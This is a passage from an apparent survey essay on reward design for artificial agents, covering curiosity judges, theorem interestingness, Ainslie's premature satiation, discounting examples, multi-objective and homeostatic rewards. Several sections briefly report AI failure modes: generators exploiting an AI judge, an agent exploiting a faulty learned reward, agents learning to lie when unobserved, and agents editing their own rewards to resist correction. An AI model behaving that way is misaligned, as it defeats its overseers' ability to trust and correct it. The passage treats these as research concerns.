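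*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the successor system, writes both its tasks and their environments in code. It can consider only a few earlier tasks when it proposes a new one, so it makes a second check afterwards, asking a language model whether the new task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in its archive. The designers compare this to a researcher who has an idea and then searches the literature to see if it is new. The check also makes use of language models often being better at judging solutions than at producing good ones.

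Zhang and colleagues expected any such judge to fail once a system optimized against it. A task generator trained on the judge's ratings might learn to produce tasks that scored highly but that people found dull. The researchers proposed to keep correcting the judge with human ratings. This would help if people could review tasks as fast as the generator found new ways to exploit the judge, but the experiments did not test that.

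Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise a different objection, which is that the judge in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next, while humans and machines know different things and learn in different ways. A language model also has no special insight into what it is about to learn. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants machines to make discoveries beyond the reach of human intuition, but it matters less for Looks, who wanted the weights to reflect human interests. In Crafter and BabyAI, the system measured learnability from the agent's own results and used the language model only to judge interest, which seems the right way to divide the work.

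It is also possible to estimate the weights from what people choose. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this for Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics. The value of theorem $x$ to evaluator $c$ is a weighted sum of its measurable features:

$$I_c(x) = \langle w_c, \varphi(x) \rangle, \qquad w_c = w_0 + \delta_c$$

The features $\varphi(x)$ include the length of the statement, the size of the proof and the range of subfields it draws on. The weights $w_0$ are common to all evaluators, and $\delta_c$ is the evaluator's own taste. Gangloff estimated them from three kinds of choice mathematicians had made: which theorems contributors marked as the main results of a file, which appear on curated lists, and which have a name.

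The features ranked a theorem that mathematicians had singled out above one from the same subfield that they had not 78 per cent of the time for main results and 83 per cent for named theorems and curated lists, where chance would be 50 per cent. No single feature did as well. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which other researchers have used as a measure of interest, scored 67 to 69 per cent. A language model given only the statements scored 76 to 81 per cent, and combining its ratings with the features gave 81 to 87 per cent. When also given the proofs, the model matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model having learned which results people teach and survey. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might do better.

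The evaluators agreed surprisingly closely. The common weights alone kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the accuracy above chance. Judging by these features, algebraists and probabilists did not seem to want different things from a theorem. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but the differences were small.

This is encouraging for Looks, who needed some common set of weights to exist. But the common weights favour theorems with deep, broad proofs that are long relative to their statements. Fermat's Last Theorem fits that description reasonably well, but an agent could also earn the reward by giving a short statement a needlessly long proof. Gangloff used the weights to predict mathematicians' choices, not to train an agent, so nobody knows how well they would work as a reward.

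Agreement is weaker outside professional mathematics. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's ratings of mathematics problems with those of several language models. The models' ratings partly matched people's, but only one model came close to reproducing how ratings varied between people. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) found that GPT-4o's judgments of images partly agreed with people's, and used the model's choices between pairs of images to train a system that ranks them. This saves human labour, but the new system is likely to inherit GPT-4o's errors. Gangloff's evaluators were mostly groups, in which individual differences average out. A designer who uses one set of weights for everyone also averages out these differences, and has to decide how much it matters that some people are far from the average.

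### Using up a pleasure too soon

Looks's other amendment is about timing. Schmidhuber had proposed that someone looking at a complex painting should move their attention between its parts in whatever order gives them the most new, quickly learnable compression. Looks objected that a hyperbolic discounter cannot choose this order voluntarily, because it will go to whichever part rewards it soonest. He suggested that the experiences people find most aesthetically rewarding are those whose own structure keeps them from being satiated too soon.

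He took that term from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose book *Breakdown of Will* appeared in 2001. In *Uncertainty as Wealth*, Ainslie (2003) gives a version of the theory that starts from the puzzle of why people don't produce pleasant feelings for themselves all the time, if they can.

Ainslie thinks emotions are partly a kind of behaviour, which people repeat when it is rewarding. Most psychologists would say emotions are automatic reactions to events, so people can't produce them at will. People can suppress their anger or dwell on it, however, and actors learn to summon real emotion on stage. An actor might start by recalling a sad memory, but with practice the feeling comes more easily and the memory matters less. If the feeling were only a conditioned reflex, it should fade when repeated without its original cause.

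Ainslie's answer to the puzzle is that pleasure depends on appetite, which takes time to build. Someone who snacks all afternoon will not enjoy dinner much, even if at noon they would have preferred a good dinner. Each snack is available immediately, so a hyperbolic discounter gives it too much weight. He thinks emotions work the same way. A person who can have a pleasant feeling at any moment will have it whenever they feel a little appetite for it, so the appetite never grows.

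This is why self-made pleasures fade. A daydreamer can imagine winning the race or getting the girl at any time, so they do it too soon and too often. According to Ainslie, the only remedy is to tie the feeling to occasions that are rare enough and hard enough to predict. Rarity gives the appetite time to recover. Unpredictability matters because people also use up a pleasure by anticipating it, so a reader who has guessed the ending of a detective story has already had part of the reward.

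Fiction and other people both supply such occasions. A novelist decides when the lovers meet, and the reader, unlike a daydreamer, has to wait without knowing when that will be. A reader who skips to the last page gives up this advantage. Other people are even harder to predict than novels, and nobody can make them act as they would in a daydream. Ainslie observes that, physical hungers aside, most of what people strongly want is events that bring on emotion, and that the great novels are about love, glory and revenge.

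Ainslie considers hyperbolic discounting well demonstrated and finds moderate evidence for his account of willpower, but he presents his account of emotion and satiation as a theoretical model. The model's central claim, that people consume pleasures faster than is good for them, needs its own experiments.

Ainslie and Schmidhuber also explain boredom differently. For Schmidhuber, a song becomes boring because the listener has learned its regularities, so waiting a month would make no difference unless the listener forgot some of them. Ainslie's explanation is that the listener has run out of appetite, which a month without the song should partly restore. Most people have gone back to a song they were sick of and enjoyed it again. This fits Ainslie's explanation better, although forgetting could account for some of the renewed enjoyment.

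### A puzzle with the answers in the back

A small example shows how pacing can help. An agent has a puzzle book with the answers printed at the back. When it reaches a puzzle, it can look up the answer and earn 10 at once, or solve the puzzle and earn 18 one step later. With a paced edition that leaves out the answers, it earns 16 one step later, slightly less than 18 because it sometimes gets stuck and can't look up the answer. The table shows what each option is worth to a hyperbolic agent with weight $1/(1+t)$ and to an exponential agent with weight $0.9^t$.

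| | Peek | Solve | Paced edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, three steps ahead | 10/4 = 2.5 | 18/5 = 3.6 | 16/5 = 3.2 |
| Hyperbolic, at the moment of choice | 10 | 18/2 = 9 | 16/2 = 8 |
| Exponential, three steps ahead | 7.3 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Exponential, at the moment of choice | 10 | 16.2 | 14.4 |

Three steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent wants to solve the puzzle. If it is sophisticated, it knows that it will peek, so it values the ordinary book at only 2.5 and chooses the paced edition, which it values at 3.2. If it is naive, it expects to solve the puzzle, so it values the ordinary book at 3.6 and turns down the paced edition. It then peeks and gets 10. The exponential agent buys the ordinary book, solves the puzzle and gets 18.

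The sophisticated agent has to decide before the moment of choice. One step ahead, it still prefers the paced edition, by 5.3 to 5, but when the choice arrives it prefers the answers, by 10 to 8.

As Looks predicted, the sophisticated agent prefers the experience that limits how fast it can take the reward, even though a more patient agent could get more from the other one. The naive agent prefers the other one, and Looks did not say which kind of agent people are. A naive agent might still come to prefer the paced edition by trial and error, if it remembered that paced books had given it a reward of 16 and ordinary ones only 10. In the same way, someone can love detective stories without knowing that they are impatient.

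It is also unclear why solving should be rewarded more than peeking. Compression progress on a fixed body of data adds up to the same total however quickly the agent makes it. The agent gets 3,000 from the song whether it takes an hour or a year to work out the harmony. Solving a puzzle may teach the agent a method it can use elsewhere, which would justify the extra 8. But compression progress doesn't explain why speed alone sometimes spoils the pleasure, as with the snacks. Explaining that requires something like Ainslie's appetite, which Looks mentioned only through the term "premature satiation" and did not build into the reward.

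### Can an impatient agent choose the best order?

Looks's word "incapable" is too strong. In the example, the hyperbolic agent peeks only because the two rewards are fairly close. If the reward for solving the puzzle were more than 20, it would be worth more than 10 at the moment of choice, and the agent would solve the puzzle without help.

A sophisticated agent can also commit itself in advance, as Strotz did with his salary. Scott-Kakures's (2002) review of Ainslie's book, *Breakdown of Will*, describes other ways. A spendthrift can hand over their wallet before going shopping. Someone who has decided to stop smoking can tell everyone they know, so that a lapse would be humiliating. Even pigeons sometimes bind themselves in advance. In the puzzle example, the agent could tear out the answers and leave them with a friend. Three steps ahead, this is worth 3.6 to the agent, compared with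 3.2 for the paced edition, so it would voluntarily commit to the best sequence at that point.

These tactics have weaknesses. Scott-Kakures imagines a smoker who has told everyone he is quitting but takes long drives alone in the country to smoke. Ainslie therefore puts more weight on making a whole series of choices at once, which needs no outside help. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006), he argues that this is what people mean by willpower, and reports experiments in which choosing in series made subjects less impulsive.

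Suppose the agent meets a new puzzle every two steps. The table adds up the values at the moment the agent reaches the first one.

| Puzzles in the series | Peek every time | Solve every time | Peek now, solve the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.5 |

With one puzzle, the agent peeks. With two, it slightly prefers solving both to peeking at both, and with three the difference is larger. The later puzzles are far enough away that the agent sees their rewards in nearly their true proportions, so the advantage of solving them outweighs the temptation to peek at the first. An exponential agent would prefer peeking no matter how many puzzles were added. With a discount factor of 0.5, peeking at the first puzzle has a value of 10 and solving it has a value of 9, and the ratio is the same for every later puzzle.

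The difficulty is that the agent always prefers the plan in the last column, to peek now and stop afterwards, and it will prefer the same plan at the next puzzle. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's successive selves. The agent sticks to its rule only if it believes that peeking today would make it peek next time too, so that the plan in the last column is not really available.

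The philosopher Michael Bratman questioned whether this belief is reasonable. As Scott-Kakures explains his objection, having resisted a drink yesterday may help me predict what I will do today, but it doesn't obviously give me a reason to resist. When I decide what to do, I am supposed to weigh the options, not forecast my own behaviour. This is a fair point about rationality, but it weakens the theory less as an account of psychology, because people who break a resolution do often stop trusting themselves to keep it. An artificial agent that predicted its own choices from its record could work the same way.

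So a hyperbolic agent can choose the best sequence by committing to it or by bundling its choices. Looks is more careful in his closing statement, where he says only that people will prefer experiences that limit the rate of consumption to ones where they must regulate it themselves. He thus allows for self-control but treats it as something people would rather avoid.

Ainslie gives a better reason for that preference than Looks does. Willpower can stop someone from peeking, but it can't stop them from anticipating, and it makes anticipation worse. Ainslie writes in the book that the will only works on tasks with regular, clear-cut steps, and that this regularity wastes the appetite the reward depends on. A reader who allows themselves exactly one chapter a night no longer reads too fast, but they have turned the novel into a routine and still need a writer who can surprise them. This supports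 a stronger version of Looks's claim, in which even people with perfect self-control want something outside themselves to supply the surprises. Pacing also has to do more than impose a delay, because a known delay before a known reward doesn't protect the appetite.

### What an agent built this way would do

Looks told designers to bear both amendments in mind but didn't explain how to implement them. The weights belong in the reward function, and an agent with good weights would choose to study people and their world over pseudorandom strings. Pacing could be added in several places, with different results.

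A designer could give the agent hyperbolic discounting, which is what makes people want pacing. The agent would then be impatient for its own discoveries, as people are. It would take the quick findings from each subject and put off the problems that needed longer work, unless it foresaw this and locked itself into projects that released their results slowly. Hyperbolic discounting would lower the agent's performance. In the example, the naive agent gets 10 and the sophisticated one gets 16, while an exponential agent would get 18.

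Another option is to keep exponential discounting and add a bonus for paced experiences. The exponential agent already solves the puzzle without help, so a bonus of less than 2 would not affect its choice. A larger bonus would make it choose the edition without answers and lose 2 each time, even though it isn't tempted to look at the answers.

Pacing makes more sense in an agent that produces things for people. A patient agent writing a mystery for human readers should hold the solution back, even though the agent itself could see the solution from the start and still enjoy working it out. To do this well, it would need a model of how its readers' appetite grows and how much they can guess. Looks provides no such model, and his paper does not distinguish between an agent that has this preference and one that understands it in others. He also says that the preference often outweighs the desire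 for compression progress, but he gives no way to measure how often or by how much. A designer would have to learn that from readers, some of whom read the last page first.

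## Several rewards instead of one

Even with weighting and pacing, the agent is rewarded only for learning. People also want food, company and relief from pain. Schmidhuber allowed for such wants by adding an external reward to curiosity, but he said little about how an agent should divide its time between the two. Other researchers think a human-like agent needs several rewards, and that the rule for combining them matters as much as which rewards are chosen.

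### Would a rewarding life be a good life?

*AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) considers AI systems that would learn what people value and then promote it. People can value something by choosing it, desiring it, judging it to be good or taking pleasure in it. These kinds of valuing can conflict, so a designer has to decide which one the AI should learn. Butlin judges a measure by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

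One candidate is the human reward function, which Butlin defines as a person's innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good and others as bad while learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are rewards in this sense, and injury and illness are negative rewards. Ice cream, books and particular friendships don't count as rewards because people have to learn to value them. The reward function is fundamental because a person's other values develop from it, in ways that depend on their circumstances.

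Butlin checks this candidate against the goods that philosophers commonly list, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include good relationships, if social rewards require real ones. Knowledge and achievement are the most likely to be missing, so Butlin draws on Schmidhuber's idea that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would include gaining knowledge and developing abilities, and other intrinsic rewards might add achievement and excellence.

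Learning has to account for less here than in Schmidhuber's theory, since it only has to cover what food and friends don't. But this account depends heavily on the assumption about relationships. If a flattering chatbot triggers the same social reward as a friend, a person could have a high-reward life without any friends.

One of Butlin's three doubts comes from the computer scientist Andrew Barto, who pointed out that in standard reinforcement learning the reward comes from outside the agent, whereas an animal has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. Barto treats the "agent" as only a part of the mind and the rest of the brain as part of its environment, so electrodes in the right place could provide a very high-reward life.

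Another doubt is whether reward consists of pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an Experience Machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and many philosophers think such a life would not be good. A pleasant life in the machine scores very highly if reward consists of pleasure, but it need not score highly if pleasure is only a signal of reward or only one kind of reward.

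People may not have a single reward function to use as the target. Psychologists widely accept that the brain uses more than one system to learn values, and these systems may have different reward functions. If reinforcement learning is a poor model of how people learn and choose, people may not have a reward function at all. Someone who favours several rewards can accept that a person has several reward functions, but would still need a rule for cases where the systems disagree.

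Butlin's test scores a life as a whole and has no discount function, so it doesn't represent time inconsistency. It could rank a life of impulsive snacking below one of good dinners only if the snacks brought less reward in total.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, would aim at what people have learned to value. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. These learned values include the books and particular friendships that Butlin's reward function leaves out. On this view, two people with identical innate rewards can end up valuing different things.

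Sotala distinguishes wanting something from liking it, since experiments can suppress one without affecting the other. He would give priority to what people like, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion. That would let an AI give less weight to some temptations, but it doesn't explain why a temptation grows stronger as it gets nearer.

### How a weighted sum lets one reward take over

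The computer scientist David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximizing a single number could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They allowed for several goals, since one number can be a weighted combination of them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the agent should receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each goal.

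A small example shows what can go wrong with a weighted sum. An agent has ten free hours a day. An hour of study earns 3 units of learning, and an hour with friends earns 2 units of company. The table scores four ways of spending the day under three rules. The first rule adds the units. The second adds their square roots, so each extra unit of the same good is worth less than the one before. The third sets targets of 12 units of learning and 8 of company, and scores how far the day reduces the squared distance from them:

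$$R = (12^2 + 8^2) - \left[(12 - L)^2 + (8 - C)^2\right]$$

where $L$ and $C$ are the day's units of learning and company.

| Hours of study, company and rest | Sum | Square roots | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | **30** | 5.5 | −180 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 26 | **7.1** | 172 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 20 | 6.3 | **208** |
| 0, 10, 0 | 20 | 4.5 | −80 |

If the agent maximizes the weighted sum of its rewards for learning and company, it studies all day. Changing the weights doesn't produce a balanced day. If company counts for less than 1.5 times as much as learning, the agent never sees its friends, and if it counts for more, the agent never studies. If the agent instead maximizes the sum of the rewards' square roots, it studies for six hours and spends four with friends. With a target for each reward, it studies for four hours, spends four with friends, and then rests.

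Now suppose the agent finds a source of learning that yields 300 units an hour, like the pseudorandom strings that troubled Looks. Under the sum, the agent would choose company only if company had a weight of more than 150. With square roots, it still spends all but four minutes of its ten hours studying. With logarithms, it spends five hours on each, however much study yields. With targets, it reaches its 12 units of learning in under three minutes and spends the next four hours with its friends. Diminishing returns therefore ensure balance only if they diminish fast enough, and a target is the surest protection against a reward that the agent can easily manufacture.

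Vamplew and colleagues stress another limit of weighted sums when choosing between fixed options. Suppose a researcher's job offers 10 units of learning and no company, a host's job offers the reverse, and a teacher's job offers 4 of each. The agent must pick one and keep it. If the two weights add up to 1, the teacher's job always scores 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. No weighting ranks the teacher's job first, although adding the square roots of the two amounts does. Some rules can't be written as a single number, such as one that puts safety first and uses everything else only to break ties.

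The targets in the table still produce a single number, $R$. An agent that keeps running totals could receive each hour's change in $R$ as an ordinary reward and would learn the same balanced day. So Silver and colleagues can accept most of the example if they give up fixed weights.

A vector also lets an agent adapt faster when goals change. An agent that sees the separate rewards can learn about both while pursuing one, so it can change its behaviour almost at once if someone decides that company matters more. An agent that sees only the total would have to start again, because it has learned nothing about the parts. This seems the best practical reason to keep the rewards separate. Vamplew and colleagues agree that one number is enough to produce knowledge and learning, but they think several are necessary for social intelligence, for example when a speaker wants to persuade someone without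 losing their trust.

### Rewards that satiate

Animals seem to work more like the agent with targets. Rats normally dislike intense salt, but Sotala reports that rats that are short of salt start wanting it even before they have tasted it in that state. The value of salt to a rat depends on how much it already has.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds this into the reward. Each need has a set point, the level at which the agent should keep it, and the drive $D$ measures how far the agent is from its set points. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the standard formula:

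$$r_{t+1} = \beta (D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad \beta > 0$$

The agent gets a positive reward when the drive falls and a negative reward when it rises. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward after $T$ steps is $D_0 - D_T$. This total can never exceed $D_0$, the drive the agent started with.

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle such rewards. He objects to simply adding rewards together because this treats goods as perfect substitutes, as if extra food could make up for a lack of water. In one world, the agent loses points for eating too little or too much. In others, it must balance food against drink, or collect both gold and silver, which have diminishing returns. Pihlakas hopes that an agent that recognizes when it has enough will have less reason to act in extreme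 ways.

With unlimited rewards for food, the best standard learning algorithm scored 19.9, the same as a set of handwritten rules. The learning algorithms did badly with penalties for hunger and overeating. After about a million training steps, they scored between −90.7 and −92.4, about the same as an agent acting at random (−90.8), while the handwritten rules scored 8.2. Even when Pihlakas used the same map for training and testing, their best score was −72.9. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, scored −92.8 in the single trial that he could afford.

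The handwritten rules show that the task is possible, so the failures came from the learning algorithms. These were old and trained only briefly, and a current agent would probably do better. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found a subtler problem in language models, which understood the goals and often balanced them for many steps but then drifted into maximizing one. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will keep to a satiating goal written into its prompt.

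Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can satisfy its needs directly, a small-scale version of Butlin's worry about brain stimulation. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it had needs to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Its total drive started at 0.75, so it could earn at most 0.75 from satisfying its needs in one attempt. Metoyer then added a button that reset all the needs to zero.

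Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button and in 2 with it. They learned a second task in all 20 runs without the button and in none of 20 with it.

This outcome doesn't maximise the reward. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75, while one that pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task could earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. The agents didn't become addicted to the button either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in some runs they pressed it less often than chance. Metoyer thinks they failed to learn the task, presumably because their needs were already low and the small rewards along the way had disappeared. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each press restored success in all 20 runs, while subtracting 0.01 restored it in only 3.

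A limit on the total reward therefore removes the incentive to press the button forever, but the agent may still never discover anything better. Crowding out also returned in a new form when the needs grew quickly, with 18 of 20 agents without a button repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. In recorded runs of such agents, this kept one need low while the other two stayed close to their maximum. They would have earned more by finishing the task. Agents in the second task gave up this habit during training, so it isn't inevitable.

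### Appetite and impatience

A need that grows back seems like the appetite that Ainslie described and that Looks left out of his reward. The standard formula doesn't capture it because it penalizes the agent for getting hungry. If the drive is the square of the need, the agent loses 0.25 when the need grows from 0 to 0.5, and gains 0.25 from a snack that removes it. When the need grows from 0 to 1, the agent loses 1, and gains 1 from a dinner. Both total zero, so the agent gains nothing by saving its appetite, and with any discounting it slightly prefers to snack.

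A designer can change this by rewarding relief without penalizing hunger. Suppose the need is 0.5 now and grows by 0.5 each step. The agent can snack now and again one step later, for a reward of 0.25 each time, or wait one step and get a reward of 1 from dinner. The table compares an exponential agent with $\delta = 0.99$ and a hyperbolic one with $k = 3$.

| | Two snacks | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
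| Exponential, at the moment of choice | 0.50 | **0.99** |
| Hyperbolic, three steps ahead | 0.04 | **0.08** |
| Hyperbolic, at the moment of choice | **0.31** | 0.25 |

This reproduces Ainslie's premature satiation. It requires both an appetite and hyperbolic discounting, since an agent that discounts exponentially waits for dinner. The drawback is that the reward no longer has a limit, because the agent can keep getting hungry and eating.

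Metoyer's agents had appetites of a sort, but they discounted exponentially, with $\delta = 0.99$, and so had no tendency to reverse their preferences. Pihlakas's penalties punish an agent for overeating, but they don't determine whether it will want to eat too soon.

Having several rewards can produce time inconsistency in another way, if a designer discounts each reward at its own rate. A designer might do this because some needs are more urgent than others, as Vamplew and colleagues point out: pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. A single reward signal could combine the two by penalizing pain heavily at once and hunger only once it has grown, although Vamplew and colleagues conclude that it couldn't. Suppose instead that an agent discounts the reward for learning by half per day and the reward for company by a tenth per day. It will have to choose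 between a discovery worth 10 and an evening with friends worth 8.

| | Discovery | Evening with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Three days ahead | 10 × 0.5³ = 1.3 | **8 × 0.9³ = 5.8** |
| On the day | **10** | 8 |

The agent promises to go out and then stays at home with its discovery, although it discounts both learning and company exponentially. Its preferences would be consistent if it valued only one of them, but it discounts them at different rates, so their relative value changes as the day approaches. Looks attributed people's inconsistency to the shape of a single discount curve, but an agent with several drives could behave the same way without any curve of that shape. To avoid this, a designer has to discount every reward at the same rate.

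### Social drives

Adding more rewards does not help much if all of them are the wrong kind. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, makes this point in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to a plan by Silver and Richard Sutton, another leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Their plan is to draw rewards from measurable signals in the world and let a flexible system choose among them. Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions, and argues that a clever way of choosing among the signals makes no difference if every combination of them would produce a dangerous agent.

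He objects that nearly all reward functions in use depend only on what an agent visibly does. A penalty for lying then works like a penalty for getting caught, and a capable agent will learn to lie when nobody can tell. Some human drives, by contrast, respond to a person's thoughts. Someone who realizes an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels the reward then, although nothing has happened outside their head. Curiosity is also this kind of reward because it depends on what the agent has learned.

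Byrnes thinks the brain's reward function has many innate parts. Eating when hungry feels good, pain feels bad, and people have a drive to be liked and admired. They also feel rewarded when they believe a friend is happy, even one far away. He treats people as evidence that some combination of rewards can produce agents that aren't ruthless. But nobody has written this combination as code. People's drives vary in strength, and Byrnes thinks the extremes usually go badly, so a designer would have to find workable settings by experiment. An AI that passed the tests might still feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

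Byrnes's account has no discount function, but it suggests how people sometimes overcome impatience. He argues that people constantly imagine how they look to those they admire and get a small immediate reward for it, which they experience as pride. In the earlier puzzle-book example, the hyperbolic agent looked up the answer because peeking was worth 10 and solving was worth 9. If choosing to solve the puzzle had also brought an immediate burst of pride worth more than 1, the agent would have solved it. A social drive could therefore partly substitute for willpower as Ainslie describes it, by providing part of a distant reward immediately.

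People also act against their rewards in advance. Many avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicts, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes describes the reward function as favouring the drug, but the person's learned values as outweighing it. Such precommitment is sensible for a person, but the same behaviour in an AI agent is alarming to its programmer, because an agent that edits its own rewards to protect its current goals may also resist correction.

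### Rewards that come from other people

Innate drives can't explain why people in different cultures come to enjoy different things. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval and then reward themselves with the prediction. The agent's reward is

$$U = R_e + P R_s + (1 - P) R_i$$

where $R_e$ comes from the environment, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the agent's own prediction of it. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is there and 0 when they are not.

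In the experiments, the agent moved around a small grid and received a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. The caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 attempts, the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, since moving now brought only penalties. An agent with the internal reward carried on as well as if the caregiver had stayed. After training with only one obstacle, it also kept learning in harder grids with five, and did about as well there as an agent that still had the caregiver's rewards. In a further test, the caregiver rewarded the agent for clearing a boulder out of another player's way, and the agent internalized that reward too.

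How well the method works depends on how accurate the prediction is. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. It had found loops that its faulty reward model scored highly. A child with a slightly wrong idea of what pleases its parents will usually find out when it sees them again, but this agent had no way to discover its error.

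The formula adds its three rewards together, so one could still crowd out another, as in the weighted sum. It does show where a reward can come from when nobody writes it by hand. It doesn't represent time inconsistency either, because the agent discounts exponentially, with $\delta = 0.99$, and the internal reward predicts only the approval for the current action. If the caregiver praised quick results, the agent would learn to value speed, but it wouldn't make plans and then abandon them.

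In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant and colleagues (2025) propose using written rewards as a foundation and letting learned ones adjust to the people the model serves. They point out that language models are usually trained on people's preferences between answers, which are expensive to collect and leave the values implicit and hard to inspect. Written rewards that state moral values explicitly are cheap and transparent, but they are simple and can't adapt to different users.

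This is a reasonable division of labour, but it needs a rule for conflicts. If the rewards are simply added together, strong enough user preferences could outweigh the written morals. Pihlakas describes an alternative from work by Vamplew and colleagues, in which the agent first brings its safety goals up to a set threshold and only then pursues the rest. Neither a written moral reward nor a learned one has to include a preference about delay. However, a reward model trained on people's choices may well learn their impatience as if it were another thing they want.

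### Who chooses the rewards and the weights?

The main objection to all these proposals is that they replace one specification problem with another. A designer no longer has to find one formula for everything people value, but must list the rewards, set their strengths and decide how they combine. In the ten-hour-day example, the agent balanced study and company because someone had chosen targets of 12 and 8, and with targets of 30 and 0 it would have studied all day.

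One reply is that a combining rule with diminishing returns makes errors in the weights less harmful. Suppose the two goods matter equally, but the designer mistakenly gives company twice the weight of study. Under the sum, the agent switches from ten hours of study to none, and the day's true score falls by a third, from 30 to 20. Under the square roots, it cuts its study from six hours to about 2.7, and the true score falls by only 6 per cent.

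That protects only the goods on the list. If friendship isn't listed, the agent gives it no time under any of the rules, and Arbital's warning about a nearly complete specification applies again. A satiating agent at least stops when it has had enough, with two hours left over in the example. That makes it less likely to use up whatever its designer forgot. This is probably the best safety argument for satiation, although it assumes that the agent can tell when its needs are met and doesn't spend its spare time guarding against future shortages.

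Supporters of vector rewards can also argue that the weights don't have to be right the first time. Because the agent learns about each reward separately, people can watch what it does and adjust the weights. This works as long as they notice when the weights are wrong and the agent accepts the change. The main concern is an agent that resists the change by editing its own rewards to protect its goals.

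The weights could also come from people, through a caregiver's approval or a record of their preferences. This replaces the designer's guess with a prediction, which can be wrong in the ways Rong and Kleiman-Weiner found. There may not always be a correct weight to predict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them is correct. A vector can record that one life has more friendship and another more knowledge without ranking them, but an agent deciding how to spend an afternoon still has to choose between them.

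## Inferring the reward from behaviour while modelling impatience

A designer who doubts every hand-written list of rewards can instead have the agent infer what people value from what they do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

To infer a person's reward from their behaviour, the agent needs a model of how people choose. Most algorithms assume that people pick the best action apart from random mistakes. But a smoker who wants to quit and still smokes makes the same mistake every day. An algorithm that allows only for random mistakes will infer that he values smoking more than quitting, and it may still predict his behaviour very well.

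*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models a person who may be impatient or misinformed. Its program infers the person's preferences, beliefs and impatience all at once.

### A model of an impatient chooser

In the model, a person in situation $s$ gives each action $a$ an expected utility:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

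Here $U(s,a)$ is the utility of the action itself, $d$ is how many steps away it is, and $k$ sets how steeply the person discounts. The second term is what the person expects afterwards, from taking action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. The person then chooses with some randomness:

$$C(a; s,d) \propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the choice is random, and as $\alpha$ grows the person picks the best-looking action more and more reliably.

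When a person chooses, the action is immediate, so $d$ is 0. Sophisticated people also use $d = 0$ to predict $a'$, while naive people use $d+1$.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people looking for lunch. The numbers here are invented, with $k=1$, a donut worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe worth 18. One donut shop is five steps away. Another is six steps away, on the direct route to the cafe, which is seven steps away. A detour that passes no donut shop reaches the cafe in nine steps.

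| Destination | Steps | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Donut shop on the direct route | 6 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Cafe, direct route | 7 | 18/8 = 2.25 |
| Cafe, detour | 9 | 18/10 = 1.80 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the cafe by the direct route. At the door of the donut shop, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 18/2 = 9, so she goes in. Her walk makes little sense for someone who simply prefers donuts, since she passed up a nearer shop. Beth is sophisticated and knows that she would stop for a donut on the direct route. She takes the detour, which she values at 1.80, slightly more than going to the nearer donut shop.

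An observer who knows $k$ and the value of a donut can estimate the value of the cafe. Alice's walk implies that the cafe's value is between 13.3 and 20. If it were lower, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were higher, she would have resisted the donut at the door. Beth's detour implies a value between 16.7 and 20.

A real observer knows neither number, so the program considers many possible people. Each is a combination $\theta$ of beliefs, utilities, a discount rate $k$, a noise level $\alpha$ and a type, which is naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. The program updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

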